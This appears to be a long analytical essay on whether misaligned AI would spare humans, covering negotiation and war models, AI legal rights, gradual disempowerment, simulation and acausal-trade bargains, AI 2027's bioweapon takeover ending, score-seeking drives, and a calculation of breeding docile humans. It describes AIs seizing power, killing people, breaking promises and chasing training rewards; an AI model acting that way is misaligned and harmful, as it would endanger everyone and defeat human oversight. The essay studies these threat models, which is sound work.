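Matthew Barnett thinks AIs with different goals from ours are more likely to negotiate with humans than fight them, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein illustrate the reasoning. Suppose humans and AIs are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of everything and leave the rest to the winner. Each side can expect 40% on average from fighting, so both would be better off with any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%.

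More generally, if an AI wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a share *d* of all resources, the AI expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting. The most it would give humans to avoid a war is therefore

1 − *p*(1 − *d*)

and the least that humans should accept is their own expected winnings, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

| AI's chance of winning | Share the war destroys | Least humans should accept | Most the AI would give |
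|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% | 1.99% |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

There is always some deal that both sides prefer to war, but the human share becomes tiny as the AI gets stronger. If the two sides were dividing only the Earth, the human share in the last row would give eight billion people about 300 square kilometres of land, roughly the area of Malta. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, they would need about six million square kilometres.

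If an AI instead wanted to expand to other galaxies, sheltering everyone would probably delay it by less than a month, by Greenblatt's estimate. It should therefore prefer a settlement if a war would delay it by longer than that, or would carry even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. People who could wreck power stations and chip plants might well cause a month's delay. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic "dead hand" system, which would destroy resources the AI wanted if it defeated humanity. Such threats would deter an AI much less if it could kill everyone with an engineered virus before they reacted, or if it had spread its factories beyond the Earth.

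Barnett expects AIs to spend a long time at intermediate levels of power, where these threats would matter. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) compares such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world, and uses the comparison to argue that developers would have time to find and fix problems. This period would also be the best time for humans to strike a deal.

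Making the deal last is harder. Rational opponents may still go to war if they misjudge each other's strength, want something they can't divide, or can't trust each other's promises. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these obstacles between humans and AIs. He may be right about the first two, but the third looks serious. An AI that keeps getting stronger will find it easier each year to break its promises. Humans can foresee this, which gives them a reason to attack while they still have a chance, and so gives the AI a reason to strike first.

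### Contracts with machines

Salib and Goldstein believe that present law makes this problem worse. An AI is its developer's property, so the company may delete or retrain it, and the police would help the company do so. An AI with goals of its own would expect to lose everything and have nothing to gain by behaving well. They model the situation as a game, with illustrative numbers, in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone.

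| Before AIs have rights | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If the AIs are peaceful, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Whatever the AIs do, humans do better by attacking, and the AIs are in the same position. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

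A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other wouldn't help, because after a breach there might be no court left and nobody to sue. If humans gave AIs only a right not to be deleted, that right would be fragile too. It would make AIs better off only by making humans worse off, so the AIs would expect humans to withdraw it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue anyone who damaged them or their property, as corporations already can. An AI might design a vaccine for a company in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A court can enforce a deal of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, both sides have gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than a successful attack would have brought.

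| After AIs have rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With these rights, each side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but still does best by attacking if it expects an attack, so the rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein hope that passing the law would show AIs that humans meant to cooperate. They would deny AIs some rights, including rights to privacy, self-copying and self-improvement, because an AI could use these to gain strength quickly or secretly.

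Impatience could undo the result. Salib and Goldstein leave it out of the main model and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/*r*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *r* is below 0.06%. With one trade a week, peace would be worthwhile only to a party that valued next year's gains at most about 3% less than this year's. Larger or more frequent trades would leave room for more impatience, so how much humans would have to sell matters a great deal.

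A known end date would be worse. If both sides knew that trade would stop in 2060, each would do better by attacking in the last round than by making one more small exchange. Expecting this, each would want to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the present. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation needs an open-ended future, and that their scheme fails once human work is worthless to AIs. They think it could take a very long time for human work to lose its value. But if machines could do all useful manual work within a few decades, the peace would be in danger well before then.

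The scheme also wouldn't protect people from an AI that could already win easily, as they acknowledge: "We are dead either way." Their proposal is for AIs of roughly human strength, and it might prevent an early war with them. Once people had nothing left to sell, they would need something like Assadi's argument, in which AIs respect people's property to keep their own secure.

### Treaties with Native Americans

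The United States made hundreds of treaties with Native American nations, and their history challenges the idea that a stronger party will keep its bargains. The Lakota won their treaty of 1868 by fighting until a trail through their hunting grounds was so dangerous that the army agreed to abandon its forts there. The government also guaranteed them a large reservation that included the Black Hills. In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the hills, which made the treaty more profitable to break than to keep. Miners poured in, the army fought the Lakota again, and Congress took the land in 1877, less than ten years after the treaty was made.

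The Cherokee had relied more on law and trade. Assadi describes President Jefferson's policy of persuading Native Americans to farm intensively, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without much harm. The Cherokee took up this kind of farming, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution. In 1832 they won in the Supreme Court, which held that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Soldiers marched them west anyway in 1838, and thousands died.

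Assadi argues that President Jackson's breach of faith with the Cherokee also hurt Americans, because other nations then had less reason to trust American offers and the later wars cost more. He blames the breach on racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. An AI might not have the ideology, but the second cause could easily recur, since AIs that wanted to honour an agreement might fail to restrain others that didn't.

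The settlers' own property is harder for Assadi to explain. If robbing one group makes everyone fear that they will be next, American property rights should have suffered badly. But white landowners kept buying, selling and borrowing against land that the government had recently taken from another group. They knew they weren't next because the victims were chosen by race, and the distinction between humans and AIs would be at least as clear.

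Assadi's example of a rational and total seizure is Tasmania, whose people had been isolated for some 12,000 years when Europeans arrived. The settlers killed many of them in a short war and deported the survivors, who gradually died out. He expects AIs to behave like this only if a powerful AI society meets humans suddenly, and thinks decades of working together would make it unlikely. This is less reassuring given that the Cherokee had traded with settlers and married them for generations before the United States forced them off their land.

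Some treaties did regain their force. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to half of the salmon catch, and the Supreme Court largely upheld the decision five years later. The tribes, who couldn't have taken the fish by force, won because enough powerful people had come to believe that old promises should be kept. Law might protect humans in the same way if AIs come to hold similar beliefs, but that protection would depend on what AIs value, which Hanson hoped to avoid.

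### Losing protection without a takeover

Humans could also lose the law's protection even if everyone obeyed the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't run without people. People visibly influence these systems by voting and shopping, but they also have less visible influence because the systems need them to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas.

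In the United States, pay for work has stayed at about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have that money mostly because companies need their labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Cultures are limited in a similar way, because beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out with those people.

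AI could remove each of these limits even if no AI plotted to. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose customers to one that didn't. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies could neglect schools without going bankrupt, and could police protests with machines that never disobey. AIs could keep spreading a harmful ideology no matter how many of its human followers it destroyed.

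People would presumably try to use one system to repair another, for example by voting for a basic income when their wages fell. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this makes people more dependent on the state just when the state needs them least. Companies made rich by AI would also have more money to influence elections and public opinion. A critical reply to *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, adds that people may be talked into giving up control, because nothing built into a culture that runs on AI thinking favors human values.

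*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes the economic part of this argument by comparing AI to oil. Countries that live on income from oil often treat their people badly, because their rulers can get rich without an educated or productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect in every country that can live on income from it. They want developers to spread AI's benefits widely so that ordinary people keep some economic power, and they want stronger democratic institutions.

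Norway remains one of the best-governed countries in the world despite having a great deal of oil. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which fits Drago and Laine's advice to strengthen institutions early, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and hospitals. The Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison, because their citizens have little political power and foreigners do much of the work. Most of those citizens live well, so rulers who don't need their people's labour may still look after them. However, these rulers are human, often have ties of family and religion to their citizens, and could face a revolt.

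*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AIs still needed people for important work, those people would keep some bargaining power, and voters might have decades to change the rules. This objection weakens the prediction about timing more than the underlying argument, which would apply whenever machines became able to replace people.

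Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich by today's standards but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably get food, energy or a place to live. Changes in prices alone could turn the first into the second, even if the law stayed the same.

### A shrinking share of a growing economy

A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, a forum post about Salib and Goldstein's paper, asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. They could certainly come to own nearly everything if their wealth grew faster than people's. Suppose that the whole economy grows by 5% a year and human wealth by 2%, both compounding continuously. After *t* years, the human share is

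starting share × e^(−0.03*t*)

which halves about every 23 years. After 200 years it is e^(−6), or about a quarter of one percent, of its starting level.

| Years | Size of the whole economy | Human wealth | Human share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 148 times larger | 7 times larger | 5% |
| 200 | 22,000 times larger | 55 times larger | 0.25% |
| 300 | 3.3 million times larger | 400 times larger | 0.01% |

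After two centuries, people's share of wealth has almost vanished, but they own 55 times as much as before. If the population and the price of food stayed the same, they could live extremely well on the retirement income Hanson describes, so a falling share doesn't by itself threaten survival.

Land could change that, because nobody can make much more of it. Suppose that renting enough farmland to feed everyone takes 2% of human income at the start, and that human income grows as fast as human wealth. If rents rise with the whole economy, because AIs want the same land for solar panels and factories, the rent for that farmland would grow three percentage points a year faster than human income. It would take all of that income after about 130 years and be eight times as large after 200, even though people's income could by then buy 55 times as much of everything else.

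Cheap energy could rescue them by letting them grow crops indoors, stacked in layers under lamps, on far less land. Lighting those crops would take about four times as much energy as the world uses today. An economy 22,000 times larger might supply that easily, perhaps from solar collectors in space. But if AIs bid up the price of energy as well, people couldn't afford to run the lamps. If energy use on Earth grew as fast as the economy, waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable, so most of the new industry would have to be off the planet.

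People who already owned their farmland would be safer than tenants, because they could grow their own food however high rents rose. A tax on the land's value could still force them out, since the tax would rise with the land's price while their income lagged behind. Some owners would also sell, because an AI could offer them a fortune, and their descendants would then have to live on whatever money was left.

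Native Americans lost most of their remaining land after the wars, and most of that loss was legal. From 1887 the government divided much of their communal land into private plots and sold off a large part of what remained. Many of the new owners then sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934 Native Americans held about 48 million acres, down from 138 million. Congress ended the policy that year and restricted further sales. Humans could protect their farmland in the same way, by exempting it from tax and forbidding its sale to AIs, for as long as they had enough influence over the law to keep those rules.

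## Whether simulations, aliens or distant bargains could give an AI a reason to spare humans

An AI with no interest in people might still keep them alive if someone offered it something it valued more than the resources this would take. People would have little to offer after a takeover, so the offer would have to come from someone else. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that it might come from aliens the AI meets later, from whoever may be running the AI's world as a simulation, or from distant beings whom the AI can never contact but whose behaviour it can predict.

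### What it would take to pay an indifferent AI

An AI that only wants more resources should spare people if

*p* × *R* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that sparing them brings a reward the AI wouldn't otherwise get, *R* is the size of the reward, and *c* is what the AI loses by sparing them. At about three galaxies for each year of delay, the table shows how large a reward the AI would need if it took a year to keep the Earth habitable, a month to build shelters or two days to scan everyone.

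| What the AI keeps | Galaxies lost | Galaxies needed if payment is 50% likely | If 1% likely | If one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | 3 | 6 | 300 | 3 million |
| People in shelters | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25 | 250,000 |
| Scans | 0.016 | 0.03 | 1.6 | 16,000 |

Three million galaxies is about 0.015% of what a civilisation could reach from here, so someone with enough resources could offer a large enough reward even at the longest odds in the table. But the reward has to depend on what the AI does. If the AI would receive it whether or not people lived, it would do best to take the reward and kill them anyway. The offer also has to beat any rival offer for the same planet.

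### A test the AI can't recognise

Rolf Nelson suggested on a message board in 2007 that simulations could make an AI behave, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) develops it in detail.

Suppose humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and come to own a large part of the universe. They use some of it to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, in enough detail that a young AI can't tell the simulation from reality. If no simulation is good enough, they can set aside real planets under a false sky and let life evolve there. Whenever a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, they watch whether it prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites its code so that it will let them live freely on Earth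 for at least a billion years. If it does all three, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, while an AI that harms people gets at most a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI in the real world would know that it might be in one of these tests. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is in a test and loses it one planet if it isn't, in which case it can still take the rest of the universe. If the chance of being in a test is *q*, sparing people is worthwhile when 10*q* is more than 1 − *q*, which is true for any *q* above one in eleven.

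The chance could be much higher than that. Suppose one civilisation in ten succeeds in controlling its AI, the other nine lose to theirs, and each success leads to a thousand simulated takeovers. There are then a thousand simulated takeovers for every nine real ones, so about 99% of AIs that have just taken over are in a simulation.

Ten planets wouldn't make up for a year's delay, so Matolcsi would offer more to an AI that cared about the delay. He estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach by waiting a year, allowing for rival aliens who would expand in the meantime. He thinks enough people would contribute to offer it a ten-millionth of those resources.

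The AI would have to commit itself early to sparing humans, by changing its own goals. As it spread through space, it would become less plausible that anyone was simulating so large a world, and an AI that had not made this commitment would stop sparing humans. To change its goals reliably, the AI would have to solve the alignment problem, which its makers had failed to solve. Matolcsi points out that the AI would be wise to solve it anyway before building smarter successors.

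This mechanism could secure a fairly good form of survival, because whoever makes the offer sets the terms. Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving people alone, and reduce the number in proportion to how many people it killed while taking over. He would give two planets if only some population survived in freedom, or if everyone died but lived on as conscious uploads. He would add up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind.

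One reader pointed out that a victorious AI could also simulate its own youth and let the copies pursue their goals undisturbed, so a young AI wouldn't know whose simulation it was in. Matolcsi replied that the reward takes most of the resources. An AI that wants as many planets as possible wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one, while some people would give up many to save the Earth.

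Some AIs might want things that no decent simulator would give them. If an AI loved fox-hunting, Matolcsi would offer it thirty planets instead of ten, provided it hunted robot foxes that couldn't feel anything. He accepts that no deal might be possible with an AI whose goals were entirely cruel.

Another AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical one. Matolcsi doubts that such an AI would manage a complicated takeover, but he admits that some people are shrewd in politics and would never take a simulation argument seriously. The reward also wouldn't restrain an AI in the middle of a takeover. He expects it wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would bomb the United States if this improved its chance of winning the universe.

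### Trading without contact

Matolcsi regards his proposal as a form of acausal trade, a bargain between agents who can't communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. The partners might live too far apart for any signal to pass between them, or in different branches of reality. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch. Humans may control their AI in some branches and die in others. Those who succeeded could make paperclips on behalf of an AI in a branch where humans had failed, if it let its humans live. Each side would have to work out whether the other would keep the bargain.

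Whether an AI would take part in a distant bargain depends on its decision theory, the rule by which it chooses between actions. Newcomb's problem shows how the main theories differ. A predictor who has studied you lets you take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. If the predictor expected you to take only the closed box, the closed box contains $1 million. Otherwise, it's empty.

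Causal decision theory recommends the action that will cause the best result. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. Functional decision theory recommends choosing as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of you. Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend taking only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

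An AI offered an acausal trade is in a similar position, since nothing it does can cause humans in another branch to pay.

| The AI's decision theory | A later sale to aliens | A possible simulation | Acausal trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | It spares people if it expects buyers | It spares them if a test seems likely enough | It ignores the offer |
| Evidential | The same | The same | It spares them if doing so is good evidence that others will pay |
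| Functional | The same | It looks at the total reward, however many simulations there are | It spares them if others would pay only AIs that do |

Evidential reasoning could also lead an AI to kill humans. If it thought that ruthless AIs usually prosper, it might choose to be ruthless because that choice would be evidence that it will prosper too.

Functional decision theory gives people the most hope here, but Soares argued in 2022 that it doesn't make an AI friendly. An AI that follows the theory cooperates when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. It would break its promise if humans elsewhere couldn't tell whether it had kept it.

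The number of simulations also wouldn't matter to it. In the earlier example, a policy of sparing people loses nine planets in the nine real takeovers and gains ten thousand in the simulated ones. One simulation with a prize of ten thousand planets would be worth just as much. Soares therefore considers the simulations a distraction from the trade. Matolcsi agrees about AIs that reason this way, but wants to run many simulations in case the first AI to take over is a causal reasoner that considers only whether it is probably in a simulation.

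An AI might also refuse to give in to threats, because giving in would encourage more of them. Simulators would be making such a threat if they created copies of an AI just to make them suffer for disobedience. Matolcsi rejects that as immoral, and he wants even the AIs that fail the test to be better off for having existed.

### Caution and the cosmic host

An AI that couldn't identify anyone who would reward it for sparing humans might still spare them in case such a party existed, because it could kill them later but couldn't bring them back. Most of the loss from sparing people comes at the start, so once the AI had moved them into shelters, it would lose very little by waiting another thousand years. Good brain scans would preserve much of the same option, though, with far less delay.

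Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives an AI another reason for caution. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations elsewhere in an infinite universe, whoever is simulating ours, or gods. Even if the host can't reach the Earth, it could influence an AI here by predicting the AI's actions and, in response, changing things elsewhere that the AI cares about. Bostrom argues that if the host's members share rules of conduct, newcomers have both moral and self-interested reasons to follow them, and that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what those rules are.

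It isn't clear that the rules would protect people. Bostrom mainly advises humans to build an AI that respects the host, and he suggests that caring only about the welfare of life on Earth may be objectionable. The host might care more about whether a new AI is cooperative and easily satisfied. He also describes a case in which the host might prefer humans to lose control. If failed alignment attempts usually produce AIs with the same goal, and most of the host consists of such AIs, they may welcome another.

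*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique from 2026, identifies five assumptions behind the idea:

- Advanced civilisations are rational in some useful sense.
- Some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
- They have stable preferences about the cosmos.
- Those preferences give others a reason to comply.
- A superintelligence could discover them.

If each had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. Civilisations might instead hide from one another, have no interest in what others do, or shut down for billions of years until a colder universe lets them compute more efficiently. The critique does propose that many civilisations might share a rule of caution, including a preference for actions they can reverse, which would count against exterminating a species.

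A 17% chance would be more than enough reason to spare humans if the reward were large. But the AI would also have to consider hosts that admire ruthlessness. With no evidence about either kind of host, the two possibilities might roughly cancel out. That would leave the argument for waiting, but waiting protects people only until the AI thinks it has learned enough.

### Whether anyone would pay

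In a long exchange with Matolcsi, Soares raised his main objection to trade between branches, which is that humans may succeed in too few branches to compensate the AIs in the others. Suppose an AI loses a share *c* of its resources by sparing humans. If humans succeed in only a small share *s* of branches, they have to give up about *c*/*s* of their own resources to cover the AIs' losses. If *c* is a hundred-millionth, they must give up a millionth of what they own when 1% of branches succeed, 1% when one in a million succeeds, and everything when one in a hundred million succeeds.

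Soares thinks the share of branches in which humanity controls AI could be far smaller than people's estimates of the odds suggest. Giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't mean it will succeed in one branch in five. A coin that has already landed under a cup has a 50% chance of being heads as far as you know, yet it's the same way up in nearly every branch that splits off afterwards. If saving humanity from here would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the branches where it survives would have only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight, or about one part in 40 billion trillion. Humans there would struggle to secure a single star for humans in the other branches, even if they traded away everything they had.

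Matolcsi answered that the branches could have split off earlier. Small random events change which children are born, so branches that separated fifty years ago contain different researchers and politicians. Soares agreed that 75 tosses would very likely be enough over that period, and said he had meant the number to mark the point where the winners could no longer offer enough in trade for a star. But he added that the winners in older branches would have many more doomed populations to rescue and would be less attached to ours.

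The winners might also have better uses for their resources. Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so splitting it with a paperclip maker would be a bad deal. Another reader thought it would be easier to rebuild the Earth as a reserve in a universe humans already controlled. Matolcsi accepts that someone who only wants to maximize happiness should refuse the trade, because every Earth it saves uses up several planets elsewhere. But he expects plenty of people to make the trade anyway, because they don't want their friends and their friends' children to be killed. If people now living divided the reachable universe equally, 80 of them would together own a hundred-millionth of it.

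Those 80 people would have to keep their promise long after they were safe. A sceptical reader compared it to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books and action figures if they ever got rich, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of their fortune that way. He may be right about himself, but the AI would have to predict whether strangers in another branch would keep their word.

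Soares had thought that simulators would waste nearly all their effort on civilisations that never existed. While he and Matolcsi were trying to agree on the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed, Soares conceded that simulators could avoid this by watching for real species in their own territory that were about to launch a misaligned AI. The simulators could hide from the AI, see whether it gave its makers a star, and give it two stars in return if it did.

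Soares pointed out that the aliens gain nothing by hiding in that case. They could show themselves, buy the people from the AI for one star and give them a second star to live on. Whether or not the aliens hide, the AI ends up one star better off and the people have one star. He concluded that the scheme amounts to a sale to local aliens. Matolcsi still thinks the simulations would help if an AI eventually found that there were no friendly aliens within reach.

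### Selling people to aliens

An AI that kept people to sell to aliens might have to wait a long time for a customer. Matolcsi reasons that aliens who expand aggressively are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would have conquered the Earth already. Even if the AI and the aliens travelled towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would take 50 million years to meet, more than 150 times as long as our species has existed. Digital scans would be easier to preserve for that long than a living population, so the AI would scan people and let them die unless it expected customers to pay extra for the originals.

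An AI might keep humans alive to show aliens that it had treated its makers well, which might make it seem safer to deal with. But sparing people takes so few resources that it is weak evidence of good character, and distant aliens would have trouble checking whether the people were flourishing or the AI had drugged them to seem happy. Aliens that could inspect the AI's mind directly wouldn't need this evidence.

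The aliens would also have to want humans in particular. One of Greenblatt's readers doubted that many aliens would regret our absence if a trillion happy beings existed elsewhere to make up for it. The reader gave a 5 to 10% chance that trade with aliens, with or without contact, would make an AI care even a little about keeping people, and about 1% for trade with human branches.

Outsiders might also reward the AI for carrying out the threats to harm humans that Greenblatt mentions, and he thinks the results would probably be worse than death. Anyone bargaining to save the Earth would also have to outbid offers that have nothing to do with people. Soares imagines another AI offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if ours turns its last planet into staples.

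Yudkowsky and Soares call a sale of this kind the most plausible story they know in which humanity keeps living. In the version on their If Anyone Builds It website, the AI keeps records of the people it killed, and one of its probes eventually meets aliens defended by their own superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans in an "alien zoo" for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending. Some buyers might give the copies a good life out of kindness, but Soares expects few of the bidders to be friends of humanity.

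## Humans kept for another system's purposes

An AI might keep people as workers, as a reserve in case its machines failed, as subjects to study, as something to watch, or to have somebody approve of its work. People kept for reasons like these would depend on their keeper, which would decide how many of them to have, what they should be like and how well to treat them. Humans have kept other animals in this way for thousands of years, but no AI has ever kept humans.

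### The ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known picture of such a future comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China keep racing, and misaligned AIs come to run both countries and merge into a single system called Consensus-1. For a while people have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. Then the robot economy runs out of room. Consensus-1 spends about three months building factories and solar panels around the remaining towns, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons that it has let spread unnoticed. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

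In *AI 2027*, robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". *AI 2027* adds in a footnote that, arguably, only a few people died. By 2035 laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth. Engineered human-like creatures live among them and are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They spend their days in something like an office, looking at readouts of the AI's work and excitedly approving of everything.

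In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland recalled giving the particular goals of the scenario's AIs a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%. He also thinks a misaligned AI is more likely than not to leave some humans alive, since it could move everyone to somewhere like Antarctica and lose very little. His host's summary was that we may or may not stay in the human zoo.

### Approval without people

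An AI that killed eight billion people might still manufacture something like them, because of drives it picked up in training. Developers set an AI tasks, a person or a program scores its attempts, and training strengthens whatever habits led to high scores. The AI can end up wanting the scores themselves, or things that usually came with them, such as an approving response. In *AI 2027*, one early model picks up a drive towards "self-presentation", meaning that it likes to put its results in the best light. The later AI whose wishes shape the ending mostly wants to do research and gain power, and it cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. But it also has a jumble of other drives, and the creatures in the office satisfy some of them.

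While humans are in charge, an AI can get their approval only by pleasing them, but once it holds power, it can produce approval itself without having to please them. Similarly, people like sugar because ripe fruit fed their ancestors, but they now satisfy the craving with sweeteners that provide almost no nutrition.

Real people would be a poor source of approval for an AI. Suppose a human reviewer works eight hours a day and approves of half of what she sees. A creature that worked sixteen hours, approved of everything and ate half as much would supply eight times as much approval for the same food, and it wouldn't ask for a say in what the AI did next.

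*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) gives arguments for and against an AI becoming obsessed with its training score. An AI that cares about anything else will sometimes score lower than an obsessed one, and training will then push it towards the obsession. But few people or organisations turn out like this, and the nearest human comparison Kokotajlo can find is drug addiction. It is also unclear what an AI obsessed with its score would do once nobody was scoring it. An AI might instead learn to want things that merely went along with high scores, but the goals its developers intended would also go along with high scores, so it might learn those.

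In the forecast, Kokotajlo expects automatic checks and other AIs to supply nearly all the feedback in training by the time AIs are this capable. An AI trained that way might seek the approval of a grading program and have no use for anything human-like. That makes the ending with the creatures in the office less likely, but it gives actual humans no extra protection.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their point about backups, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution, to every use an AI might have for people. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they note that a human and a chess program working together beat a human alone but lose to the program alone. They also argue that if a superintelligence valued different points of view, it could design minds far more varied than humans and run them on less energy.

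This argument is strong whenever an AI wants a result and doesn't care what produces it. It is weaker if the AI wants humans themselves, as a stamp collector wants real stamps and would reject a perfect forgery. Such an AI would not accept a designed mind in place of a person. But it might keep humans without letting them live ordinary lives, just as collectors keep stamps without using them for mail.

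### The Siberian foxes

An AI that kept real people might still change them. Domestication is the best evidence of how a keeper can change an animal over many generations, and one experiment has tried to repeat its early stages.

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, for tameness. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that the experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, the experimenters bred only the foxes that were friendly to humans, whining and wagging their tails, which were about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They also occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

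*Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* reports that behaviour changed quickly within the first ten generations, and suggests that the genes for tameness were therefore already present in the founders. The tame strain now has about 300 breeding animals, which seek people out and play with them much as puppies do. Their bodies seemed to change too, and *Human Social Evolution* lists floppy ears, curly tails, shorter legs and snouts, and a mating season that was no longer strict. *Being a Dog* recounts that Belyaev and his successors also measured much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

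Later researchers noticed that the founders were hardly wild. *Fear and Foxes* explains that some of their ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had valued foxes that would reproduce in captivity. The foxes' line had spent about fifty years in cages before Belyaev began. Their skulls suggest that this mattered a great deal, since *Geometric morphometric investigation* found little difference between the tame foxes and farm foxes that nobody had selected for tameness, while both differed much more from wild foxes. The floppy ears and short snouts may not be side effects of tameness. *The taming of the neural crest* points out that most domesticated mammals show only some of these traits, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause for them.

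The criticism weakens the popular version of the story, in which ten generations turned a wild animal into a pet. But selecting for friendliness still made the foxes much friendlier. Humans may also be closer to the farm foxes than to wild ones, since most people already live in crowds and take orders from strangers.

### Ten human generations

Breeders predict how fast a trait will change with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

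*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S*, the selection, is how far the chosen parents score above the average of their generation. *h*², the heritability, is the fraction of that advantage that their children inherit. *R*, the response, is how far the children's average rises above that of the parents' generation. If the parents score ten points above average on a trait with a heritability of 0.3, their children will average about three points above the parents' generation.

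Suppose a keeper wanted docile people. Twin studies usually attribute around 40% of the variation in personality to genes, but not all of that passes reliably from parent to child, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for *h*². The table measures docility in standard deviations. About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, and only about one in 740 is more than three above it. In the strictest case, the keeper copies the fox experiment and breeds only the most docile 5% of men and 20% of women. The men average 2.06 above the mean and the women 1.40, so *S*, the average of the two, is 1.73. Average docility then rises by 0.3 × 1.73, or 0.52, each generation, and by 5.2 over ten generations.

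| Who has children | *S* | Change after ten generations | People today who are at least that docile | Children each mother needs to keep numbers steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone but the least docile fifth | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1 in 7 | 2.5 |
| The more docile half | 0.80 | 2.4 | 1 in 120 | 4 |
| 5% of men and 20% of women | 1.73 | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

After ten generations, or close to three hundred years, the strictest programme would make the average person as docile as the 800 or so most docile people alive today. The gentlest programme would be much harder to notice. Most people would have families of ordinary size, and one person in five would remain childless, as many people do now. The average person would still become about as docile as someone in the most docile seventh of people today.

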